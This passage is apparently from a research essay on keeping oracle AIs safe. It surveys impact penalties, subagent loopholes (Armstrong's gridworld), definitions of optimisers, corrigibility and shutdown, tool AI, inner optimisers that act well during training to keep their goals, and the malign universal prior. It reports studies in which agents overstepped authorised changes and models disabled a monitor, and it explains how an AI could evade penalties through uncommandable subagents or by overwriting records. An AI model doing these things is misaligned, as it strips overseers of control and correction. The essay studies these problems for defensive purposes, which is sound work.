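SafeLife has billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, so these results are encouraging. But the agent still caused at least a quarter of the original side effects on every task. Turner and colleagues also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting value. This prevented more side effects on two of the tasks where nothing else changed, but the agent usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

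The agent's behavior also depends on the weight given to the side-effect penalty. When the weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the SafeLife agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the first useful plan is also harmless. The river oracle's plan of running its own model meets that condition, because calculating has almost no measured effect. The suggestion is less reassuring if an honest forecast would have large effects.

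### Side effects of language-model agents

A language-model agent can't calculate exactly how well it could pursue every auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those calculations with scores from other models. In text adventure games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each available action for usefulness, while five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it on matters such as honesty and harm. An action's penalty is the total difference between its Haiku scores and those of the most harmless action available.

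They also adjust the weight automatically:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the harm at step t, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.15 and η = 0.1, an action with a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.085, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. In one game, this setting cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward (55.5 points on average, compared with 54.0). A stricter target of 5% produced a violation rate of 6.2%, but the reward fell to 39.5.

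This shows that such a penalty can work on a language model, at least when the model chooses from about five actions and other models can recognise the harm. But the weight rises only after something has gone wrong. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and a flooded town would be one.

Most other recent work measures side effects without an impact measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one, as a side effect. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a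 question first. Among successful runs with unambiguous requests, the rate was 4.1%.

Adding a rule about asking for confirmation to the prompt cut these side effects by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. This resembles the trade-off in SafeLife, except that here it arises because the models stop to ask rather than because they weigh a penalty.

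Stating the limits of a task can help a great deal. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave programming agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder that might contain the only copy of some passwords. In their paired tests, Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to touch when the prompt spelled this out, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't. The software around the model also made a large difference across about 7,500 runs. OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products.

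All these tests require somebody to decide, for each task, which changes are acceptable. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) automates part of this by deriving tests for harm from existing programming tasks and the agent's observed behavior. That helps with known kinds of damage, but an impact measure is supposed to cover kinds that nobody has seen.

### Many small effects

An oracle might take over one more office computer for each question and keep it afterwards. If each computer adds 0.002 to the expected score and 0.001 to the measured change, then with a λ of 1 the gain exceeds the penalty every time. After 10,000 questions, the oracle would have 10,000 computers. The stepwise baseline doesn't prevent this, because the computers the oracle already has are part of the baseline for the next question.

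Designers could make the penalty grow faster than the change, for example by squaring the size of the change, but this gives the oracle a reason to work in small steps. A single change of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, while ten changes of 0.05 have a combined penalty of only 0.025. A limit on the total change across all questions would stop small changes from accumulating, but the oracle would eventually have to stop answering.

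Armstrong encountered a version of this problem in 2012. The first successful reduced-impact AI would affect society by being the first, so he suggested committing in advance to a million different experiments to make each run matter less. This lowers the measured effect of each run but not their combined effect.

Armstrong later found a use for the same gap. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could destroy it, but saving the planet is far too large an effect for a reduced-impact AI. He would ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate of the laser's target and another for the vertical one, and have each assume that the other's answer will be scrambled. Each AI expects the laser to miss, so it can give the correct number without predicting much impact, and the two numbers together save the planet. But two answers that are harmless separately could also combine to do great damage,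 and neither AI's penalty would reflect it.

### When the answer is the large effect

People want an oracle because its answers could change a great deal. A correct flood warning might move 10,000 people out of their homes, and a cure for cancer would change the world far more than opening one dam. Suppose the river oracle's honest forecast leads to an evacuation that changes the measured quantity by 0.6. With a λ of 0.5, the forecast's value falls from 0.800 to 0.500. Opening the dam is then the better choice, at 0.749, if the resulting flood prompts no evacuation. With a λ of 2, the honest forecast is worth −0.400, and the oracle does better by saying nothing.

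Another commenter under Armstrong's 2012 post suggested a baseline that would separate the answer from the method. The oracle would compare the world its plan leads to with a world in which a trivial program waits for a while and then prints *the same answer*. The penalty would cover the opening of the dam, which happens only under the oracle's plan, but not the evacuation, which happens in both worlds. This is closer to what the designers want than a penalty on all change, because it applies only to what the oracle does besides answering.

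It also exempts every effect of the answer from the penalty, including the harmful ones. If the oracle advised the engineer to open the gates, as it could under Bostrom's four clauses, the trivial program would print the same advice, the engineer would follow it in both worlds, and the oracle would incur no penalty for the flood.

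## Can a rule forbid the oracle to launch another optimiser?

A penalty on side effects applies to the oracle, but the oracle can leave the work to another system. Attainable utility preservation, for example, penalises only changes in the oracle's own abilities, and these may stay the same if the oracle writes a program that takes over the dam and then ignores all further commands. A ban on the oracle opening dams has the same gap, because the program is a separate system and it opens the dam.

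The designers could therefore add a rule against launching other optimisers. A small example shows what that rule would have to prevent.

### Armstrong's gridworld

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a robot that moves one square per turn and can handle anything in the eight squares around it. Three parts lie beside it, which it can assemble into a second robot with the same abilities. The first robot earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ. If γ is 0.95, a reward that arrives after ten turns is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

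The penalty has one auxiliary goal, which involves a red button. When the robot is d turns from the button, the highest value it can achieve on that goal is V = γᵈ. The robot starts eight turns away and γ is 0.95, so V is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

With the stepwise baseline, a robot that stands still incurs no penalty, so the maker only has to get through the construction without changing V:

1. It assembles the second robot without legs. Its own best route to the red button is still to walk there, so V is unaffected.
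2. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the maker wants done.
3. It attaches the legs. During the two idle turns the second robot can't get in the maker's way, so V again stays the same.
4. It stands still for the rest of the game, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

Krakovna and colleagues' correction projects both worlds forward with the maker idle. This blocks this version of the trick because the maker really is idle, so the projection includes whatever the second robot is about to do. If the projection assumes some other behaviour, the maker can program the second robot to preserve V as long as the maker behaves that way, and to act freely once the maker stops.

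The idle projection makes the penalty work much like one that uses the never-acted baseline, which compares V with its starting value of 0.66. Suppose this penalty applies only to increases in V. The robot then has to stay at least eight squares from the red button, which forces it to take a winding route of 28 turns to the blue one. A second robot can walk straight there in nine turns, so building it is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19. If construction takes five turns, the reward is worth 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, compared with 0.24 for the winding route. The penalty counts only the maker's V, which is still 0.66 when the second robot passes one square from the red button and has a V of 0.95.

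This works only if the maker gives up control of the second robot. If that robot obeyed the command "go south!", the maker could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its V would rise to 0.95. The penalty thus favours a subagent that nobody can command, which is the kind designers would least want.

The second robot is still somewhat constrained under this baseline. If its route crossed the red button, the maker's V would rise as it approached, because the maker could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting. Armstrong concludes that a limit on what the maker *could* do becomes a weaker limit on what the two robots *actually* do. In *Subagents and impact measures*, his summary of the results, he says subagents let an agent become stronger than such a penalty allows, but not weaker. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it still works with the never-acted baseline, while attainable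 utility preservation mostly fails. With the stepwise baseline, a subagent can neutralise both.

*Appendix*, an earlier post by Armstrong, gives an example with a larger gain in strength. Any robot that touches one of the glowing squares along a corridor can teleport from then on. The penalty makes the first robot zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square. If it can build a second robot instead, that robot steps onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button. One commenter, who was writing a series on impact measures, called the gap between an agent's measured power and its real power the main open challenge in the field.

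Armstrong worked out these programs by hand, so they show that the loophole exists but not that a trained system would find it. Adding more auxiliary goals would also make it harder to build a subagent without disturbing any of them. But a capable subagent, unlike a simple one, could help keep all those values steady.

An obvious repair is to count the second robot's abilities as well as the maker's, but the penalty then needs a way to identify a second robot. Armstrong points out that the maker could get the same result with a mindless machine that only moves straight ahead, or with a rolling boulder. It makes little sense to ask how well a boulder could do if it tried to reach the red button. A commenter considered measuring everybody's abilities, which avoids having to identify a second robot but would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

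Even under a perfect ban on subagents, an agent could still evade the penalty by restricting itself. In Armstrong's example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight down the short corridor. It passes close to the red button but cannot turn towards it, so its V never rises.

### Which processes are optimisers?

A rule against launching optimisers has to define "optimiser". If the term includes any process that searches for high-scoring possibilities, the rule covers a great deal of ordinary software. To fit a flood model to a river, for example, a routine tries different values for the roughness of the river bed and keeps the ones that best reproduce past floods. A database compares several ways of looking up a record and uses the quickest. An oracle that couldn't start any of these routines would have trouble forecasting anything.

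A rule that permits small searches and forbids large ones could block useful searches and still allow dangerous ones. For example, a limit of a thousand candidates would stop the oracle from fitting the flood model if that involved trying ten million combinations of values. The same limit would allow a program that looks for the most alarming email to send to the dam's engineer, since it might need to compare only twenty drafts.

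One search ranks numbers by how well they match old records, and the other ranks messages by what a person will do after reading them. A rule based on this difference would be closer to what the designers want, but it needs a boundary between calculating and acting, and the attempt to draw one with "these circuits" had trouble with radio signals and web requests. The rule would also miss the program in the original river example, which only opens some gates. Like the boulder, that program isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

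### What counts as launching one?

The word "launch" is just as troublesome. The river oracle could bring a second optimiser into play in several ways:

| What the oracle does | What then runs | When "launch" covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a search program and runs it | A new process on the oracle's computer | On any reading |
| Saves the program in a folder that the computer runs every night | The same process, some hours later | If it includes indirect causes |
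| Sends a request to an existing AI service | A service that was running already | If it includes giving work to something |
| Advises the town to install automatic gate control | Software that people choose and switch on | If it includes persuading people |

Writing and running code is the easiest case to detect, because the computer can record each new process. The nightly folder case is harder to detect, because the record shows only the computer's scheduler starting a program, as it does every night.

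The oracle could use an AI service without writing any code. Today's coding agents regularly delegate in a similar way. Willison describes one that only wrote instructions for an "Explore" subagent, paused while the subagent studied a website's files, and received a summary with everything needed to start editing. If the rule covers requests to any service that searches, it also forbids the oracle to use a web search engine. If it covers only requests to "AI", somebody has to decide which services count as AI, and the answer may change when a provider updates its software.

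Advice has an advantage over the other routes because a person has to act on it. The town's engineer can refuse to install the gate software or ask a colleague to check it. But she bases her decision on what the oracle has told her, and if the town asked how to manage its dam, it has little reason to object to a reply that recommends a program.

People also fit the definition of an optimiser. Someone who reads a flood warning considers the places she could go and picks the safest. A rule against setting any optimiser to work would therefore forbid the warning and nearly every other useful answer. An exemption for people would keep the oracle usable, but it would also permit anything the oracle does by influencing people.

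### Formal definitions of agents

Some researchers have tried to define agents precisely enough to detect them by experiment. Agents in this sense are close to optimisers that act to bring about an outcome, which are the kind designers worry about.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, and the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75, because the floor is icy. Heading right gets the cheese with a probability of

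0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and heading left with a probability of 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts heading left. That change makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not one, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test too. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before. But its designers would have built it differently if the heater had worked that way, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, because the finished policy is usually frozen and only the training process adapts.

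A ban on launching agents would therefore miss many dangerous programs, since a fixed program for controlling the gates no longer adapts once the oracle has written it. But the definition suggests a better test that doesn't require classifying the program. The designers could ask whether the oracle would have written a different program if the dam had worked differently. Suppose opening the gates lowered the river at the town instead of raising it. If the oracle, knowing this, would have written a program that closes the gates, it is using the program to control the river. The designers have to apply this test to the program rather than the forecast, because an honest forecast should also change when the dam does.

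Counting agents causes more trouble. In one example, a person and a robot pursue the same goal, and the method of Kenton and colleagues wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It could likewise count an oracle and a subagent that shares its goal as one agent. In another example, the method finds two agents in a common design for a single learning system. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor follows its advice. The method counts them separately because they have different objectives, but it finds only one agent when the same system is described with fewer variables. A rule against launching *another* agent could thus permit the subagent and forbid an ordinary machine learning system, depending on how somebody drew the diagram.

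In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, Biehl and Virgo ignore how a system came to exist. They ask whether someone can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and its behaviour as a solution to a POMDP, a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. A frozen program could meet this test, but even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world. A ban on everything that meets the test would therefore include machines that can't affect anything.

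MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed towards some goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal helps to predict its behaviour. For every level of success at the goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, and use the one that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision with n options, the score is

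E[log P(action)] − log(1/n),

where P is the probability that this best model gave to the action the system took, and the second term is what blind guessing would achieve. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, with two directions to choose from, scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. One that always heads for it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The highest possible goal-directedness score grows with the number of decisions, so a single threshold would be a poor rule. A program that decides once whether to open a dam can't score more than 0.69, while a routine that makes a thousand two-way choices as it fits a flood model could score up to 693. The designers could instead measure goal-directedness only for goals that concern the river. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so the fitting routine, which can't affect the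 river, would score 0, while the dam program could still score up to 0.69.

That is an improvement, but it works only if the designers have thought of the river. A subagent that works towards something they didn't measure gets a misleadingly low score, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, so the designers again need a complete list. By the same theorem, a program that would seize the dam scores zero for the river in any test environment where it has no dam to open, so tests there would not reveal it. Computing the score also requires trying out different policies in the environment, which may take too much computing when there are many variables, and MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments used a grid of only 40 squares.

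The score can also change with circumstances. Armstrong's second robot does nothing for two turns, and a measurement taken during those turns would reveal little about the rest of its program. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reading a network's learned algorithm directly might handle such changes better, though they say that research is still at an early stage.

### Safeguards that successors inherit

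Designers might not need to forbid subagents if every subagent had to obey the same rules as its maker. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) discusses a similar requirement for corrigible systems, which tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to correct them. It lists five conditions for a goal that makes a system respect its shutdown button. The fourth is that the system should have a reason to build subagents and successors "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands."

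They reject the simplest approach, subtracting points for building new agents without shutdown buttons, because the system would still search for a way around the penalty. They object to the search itself, even if it would probably fail, and compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread.

They then examine a method called utility indifference, which gives a system no reason to care whether anybody presses the button. Let U_N be the score for the system's normal work and U_S the score for shutting down properly. If somebody presses the button, the system receives U_S plus a correction,

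f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses],

so that it expects the same total either way. The correction depends on what the system did beforehand, and this is where the method fails. Suppose the system is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would cost it 0.01 points of normal work. With invented figures, the comparison looks like this:

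| | Machines stop | Machines keep going |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |
| U_S if somebody presses it | 0 | −100 |
| Correction f | 9.99 | 110 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 9.99 | 10 |

The system prefers machines that keep going, because the correction fully offsets the disaster. It would make the same choice if the −100 were −1,000,000. Soares and colleagues prove that a system of this kind won't accept any loss, however small, to keep its subagents stoppable.

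It is also unclear how much a system *should* sacrifice to preserve shutdown. If it must preserve shutdown whatever the sacrifice, it could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that everything would still shut down. An oracle with a rule about subagents would have the same problem. It could start a small calculation and then take a year to confirm that the calculation had no way of reaching the dam.

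Later statements of the shutdown problem sometimes leave out successors. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a version by Thornley that requires the agent to shut down when somebody presses the button, and not to try to prevent or cause the pressing. An agent could meet both conditions while a subagent it had built carried on working.

Two recent proposals do cover successors. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires "corrigible progeny", and Nayebi (2026) repeats the requirement in a workshop paper. Nayebi acknowledges in the 2025 paper that the approach still relies on machine learning to produce accurate stand-ins for its safety goals. The system would therefore have to learn from examples what a subagent is, and those examples might not include a boulder or an email to an engineer.

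*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a more explicit construction. The agent can refuse corrections without penalty, so it gains nothing by working to prevent them. Its reward for each action is the value the action would have had *if the agent refused all corrections*, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent therefore does its normal work and accepts corrections. In an experiment with three language models, stating the goal in this form in the prompt cut the rate at which they disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

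To cover subagents, Hudson extends the power of refusal to corrections of any agent that the system creates, so that it has no reason to avoid creating correctable ones. A penalty then applies to any action in a set A_NRC, which contains the actions that create agents without the safeguard:

R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P · [1 if a is in A_NRC, otherwise 0].

Here Q(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to do at its original goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty δ_P is larger than the difference between the best and worst possible values of Q, so the agent can never gain by breaking the rule. If the river oracle's values all lie between 0 and 1, any penalty above 1 is enough. Hudson proves that the resulting goal preserves the safeguard in every further generation of agents, with no loss of performance until somebody requests a correction. He measures that loss against an agent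 that already faces the penalty, so the theorem doesn't show how much useful work the penalty itself rules out.

The proof assumes that the designers already know which actions belong to A_NRC. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, the set could consist of actions that train a neural network on a goal without the safeguard. That set would include training a replacement for the oracle, but not writing a twenty-line script or sending a request to an existing service.

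A subagent also has to inherit the right version of the rules. In the discussion under *Appendix*, Armstrong explains that his second robot can have exactly the same goal as the robot that made it, including the penalty. But the penalty still refers to the first robot's abilities, so it barely constrains the second.

### A ban on every new process

A much cruder rule, forbidding the oracle to start any new process, avoids most of these definitions. An operating system can refuse every such request, whether it would start a subagent or a calculator. If the oracle's machine also has no network connection, the oracle can't call outside services, and nobody has to judge what counts as an optimiser. Because the operating system enforces the rule, it doesn't depend on the oracle's goals. The equivalent in Armstrong's gridworld would be to remove the three parts.

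This seems to be the strongest reply to the subagent problem, at least for the first two rows of the table of launches. Its weakness is that a process is just a unit the operating system uses to keep track of running programs, so the oracle can run a second program inside its own process by working through the instructions one at a time. Training can also produce an optimiser inside the oracle without anyone launching it. As long as the seal holds, though, such an optimiser can't reach anything the oracle couldn't.

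The ban makes the oracle slower and less flexible. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes three AI subagents that worked in parallel and finished a job in about 12 minutes, compared with roughly 25 if the tasks had run one after another. An oracle that took twice as long would often still be worth having, but some work would be delayed much more. Flood forecasters, for example, often run a model many times with slightly different rainfall. Fifty one-hour runs take an hour on fifty processors but more than two days on one, which is too slow to forecast tomorrow's flood.

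The designers could recover much of that speed by installing the flood model themselves and allowing the oracle to run fifty copies of it and nothing else. The oracle would then be fast on the questions they had prepared for and slow, or useless, on questions that needed new software.

A milder rule would let the oracle start any process inside the sealed machine, provided the designers cut the power before anybody reads the answer. Cutting the power would stop every subagent and leave only the answer, as in Christiano's scheme with the register. The designers would not have to recognise optimisers or persuade the oracle to build subagents that can be stopped. But the answer could still contain a program, or advice to build one, so the last row of the table would remain open.

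## Would a predictor with no goals avoid the problem?

Bans, impact penalties and rules about subagents all restrain a system that searches for ways to raise its score. A system with no goals would have no reason to open a dam or borrow computers, so its designers wouldn't need rules that define those actions. Several researchers have therefore proposed an oracle that only works out a prediction and prints it.

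### Tools, compressors and services

Karnofsky calls this a "tool AI", as opposed to an agent. His standard example is Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it and leaves the driver free to ignore it. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, quotes a short program in which Karnofsky sketched a far more intelligent version:

1. Work out what the user wants, and turn that into a scoring function.
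2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed set of data.
3. Score the outcome, and remember the action with the highest score so far.
4. Report that action to the user, with predictions of what it would lead to.

This program looks for the best option, but only among actions that somebody else might take. Suppose the town asks how to keep its streets dry. The program compares sandbags, an evacuation and an early release of water from the dam, then prints whichever has the best predicted outcome. It never compares ways of doing its own work, such as borrowing a computer to predict better, because its programmers fixed how it works in advance. An answer-maximising system, by contrast, chooses its own policy π.

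Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested something even more passive in a 2008 online discussion with Yudkowsky. His machine would merge all its data into one huge probability distribution and then halt, and people would read off the probabilities they needed. He compared it to the file compression program gzip. Prediction and compression are closely related, because a character that a compression program gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, while one given 1/1024 takes ten. Legg did not think such a machine would want anything, including greater accuracy, but he accepted that it could be dangerous once people used it.

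In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that developers could get very high ability from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One service might forecast rain and another might model the river, and neither would need plans for the world as a whole. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a LessWrong post from the same year, proposes an oracle whose world model has no concept of the oracle itself. It would not consider how its output might affect the world, so it could not choose an output for those effects. It is difficult to keep that concept out of a system that otherwise learns everything it can about computers.

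The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, philanthropists gave $40 million to LawZero, the Montreal organisation he founded in June 2025 to develop a different kind of AI from today's leading models. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Each theory receives a weight proportional to

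P(data | theory) · 2^(−length of the theory in bits),

so the system favours short theories that fit the data well.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI poses the dangers they describe only if it combines intelligence, means of acting, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by giving probabilities, and it would have no goals. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another that is otherwise equivalent. A program has such a preference if its training gives one category twice as much weight as another, but not if it is trained only to give accurate probabilities.

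Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions. It would train only on a fixed set of records, so it would never earn a reward for acting on the world. This removes one premise of the argument about answer-maximising systems, namely that the score depends on what happens after the system chooses.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that a tool AI is much easier to describe than to specify. He pointed out that Karnofsky had not specified how his program would understand what the user wants, model the world, decide which actions to examine, or explain the result.

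The third part matters most for an oracle's methods. Karnofsky's program examines every possible action, which no computer could do, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new methods. To outdo them on harder problems, an oracle would also have to do original research and write its own code, so its programmers could no longer fix the steps in advance.

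Explaining the result creates a different difficulty. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check that it works. The designers could tell the tool to choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, but it would then be choosing words for their effect on a person. Yudkowsky gives a reader's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

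This reply shows that Karnofsky's sketch leaves out the hardest parts, but it doesn't show that every way of filling them in would produce a system that acts on the world. Programs that solve Rubik's Cube, for example, search only through moves of the cube. Yudkowsky says that no particular failure is certain, and that a superhuman oracle that never modifies itself is unlikely but not impossible.

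The history of ChatGPT supports Yudkowsky's doubt that software would naturally develop into tools that make suggestions. He argued that a computer doesn't ask permission before it reallocates its memory. But language models have acquired broad knowledge of the world by learning to predict text, without anyone programming that knowledge in, which makes Karnofsky's prediction function look less far-fetched than it did in 2012. However, nobody programmed how the models make predictions either, so their method could include a search that their developers don't know about.

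### An optimiser that the search finds

Yudkowsky had raised this possibility with Legg in 2008. If the compression program searches through arbitrary programs for one that predicts its data well, it might select one that does so because it contains a self-improving AI, or because it uses the machine's internet connection to take over unguarded computers. The program it found could have goals of its own, even though the search had no goal beyond finding a good predictor. Such a program is an inner optimiser, which arises through search or training without anyone having written it. It differs from a subagent, which the system launches as a separate process.

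Legg agreed that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, and said he had in mind something more like context tree weighting, a method that predicts the next symbol from the symbols just before it. For example, it could learn that after two days of rising water the river usually rises on the third. Yudkowsky asked whether this machine could infer Newton's laws, because a machine that couldn't would fall well short of what he meant by an oracle. Legg thought the plain version could not, though a different statistical method might approximate their effects. He still saw uses for it, such as predicting financial markets.

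Their exchange shows a trade-off. A predictor that can only count patterns cannot contain an inner optimiser, but it would be little help to a town that wants to know what a new dam will do. A predictor that can represent any program could answer that question, but it could also contain an optimiser. Today's neural networks are in between, because developers fix a network's size and layout but it can still learn quite complicated procedures.

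Yudkowsky's point doesn't show that the search would find a dangerous program. A program that needs an internet connection has no advantage on a sealed machine, and a program with a goal of its own must predict at least as well as programs without one to be selected.

### When would training favour an inner optimiser?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it contains the criterion for its own search. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, although people optimised its shape to keep water in. But evolution did produce optimisers, since people plan for things other than leaving descendants.

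They expect training to favour an inner search when the task is varied, because a network can't store a separate response to every situation. A program for noughts and crosses can keep a table of every position. Chess has far too many positions for a table, but the instruction to look a few moves ahead is short. A preference for simple models therefore favours search, and so does a network large enough to represent it. A penalty on computing time discourages it, because search is slow.

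The inner search also needs a criterion, which may differ from the one the developers use in training. The river oracle, for example, might learn to search for the true answer or for the one that will match the gauge record. Both criteria give the same predictions as long as the gauge works and nobody interferes with it. But if the system later gains access to the database, the second criterion gives it a reason to overwrite the record.

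The most troubling case is an inner optimiser that predicts well during training in order to keep its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The optimiser's goal must concern what happens after later rounds of training, it must model training as selecting it by some criterion, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. A predictor whose goal concerns only the present question does not meet the first condition. The second becomes easier to meet as models learn more about AI, and existing models can often recognise a test already.

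### Networks that plan ahead

There is good evidence that training can produce a search algorithm that nobody programmed. Some of it comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. It found a representation of the network's plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, and the plan improved when the network had more time to compute. The network also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute before it had to commit to a move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied the same type of network. It found internal representations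 of the squares where the network planned to walk and push boxes, and showed that altering them changed the network's behaviour.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a simpler kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible last words, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", so it had chosen the last word first and then written a line that led to it.

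Neither result shows that the network had a goal separate from its task. The Sokoban network planned how to solve the puzzles, which is what its training rewarded. A model that predicts poetry has to anticipate rhymes because poets do, just as predicting a chess player's moves well requires considering the player's plans. To show a separate goal, researchers would have to find a situation in which the task and the supposed goal call for different actions, and observe which action the network takes.

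The network's walking in circles is the finding closest to an oracle's methods, because the network moved in its environment to gain computing time. But its training had rewarded the results of its moves, so the finding is weaker evidence about a predictor that learns only from fixed records, where no move could have been rewarded.

### The universal prior

In 2016 Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor, with unlimited computing power and no goals, could end up giving answers chosen by someone else. His argument concerns the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. A prior is a set of probabilities that a predictor gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. In the universal prior the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. For data x,

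M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. To predict what comes next, the predictor lets all these programs vote according to their weights. A program of 1,000 bits has 1,024 times as many votes as one of 1,010 bits.

Some short programs describe whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose rules take very few bits and produce very complicated patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. They might work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs that influence the predictions. They could then make its output match the data that such a predictor has received so far. Their program would then keep its influence until a decision they care about, when they could change the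 output to affect that decision.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how the beings might choose which predictors to target. They would sample civilisations and find the data each one feeds to its predictor. Predictors can use different versions of the universal prior, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The beings would therefore concentrate on predictors whose version gives the beings' own universe a high probability, and whose output is most worth corrupting.

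A program with scheming inhabitants could be shorter than an honest one, because the honest one has to specify which data it is predicting. Suppose a camera feeds the predictor. To use invented figures, an honest program might need 400 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to locate the camera, or 600 in total. The scheming program might need 300 bits for a simpler universe and 50 to say where to read its output. Its inhabitants would have to divide their efforts among many targets, and if this camera's share were 2⁻¹⁵⁰, that would have the same effect as adding 150 bits. The total would then be 500, giving the scheming program 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the honest one. If the share were 2⁻³⁰⁰, the honest program would instead have 2⁵⁰ times as much. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, and not everyone accepts that scheming programs would make up most of the prior.

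People also disagree about whether the inhabitants could understand the predictor. In a discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant points out that they would have to understand it well enough to control it, with much less computing power than running it takes. Another replies that such gaps are common, because nearly every problem has algorithms of very different efficiency. This seems right for many problems, but it doesn't show that an efficient algorithm exists for this one.

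*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* presents an argument that doesn't depend on the universal prior. In it, an oracle reasons about its own situation and concludes that it is probably in a simulation, because simulations containing only the oracle and its observations would take little compute to run in large numbers. The oracle then considers that someone might run them to influence real oracles that reason the same way, so it predicts whatever the simulators would want it to predict. An oracle with no concept of itself would not reason this way.

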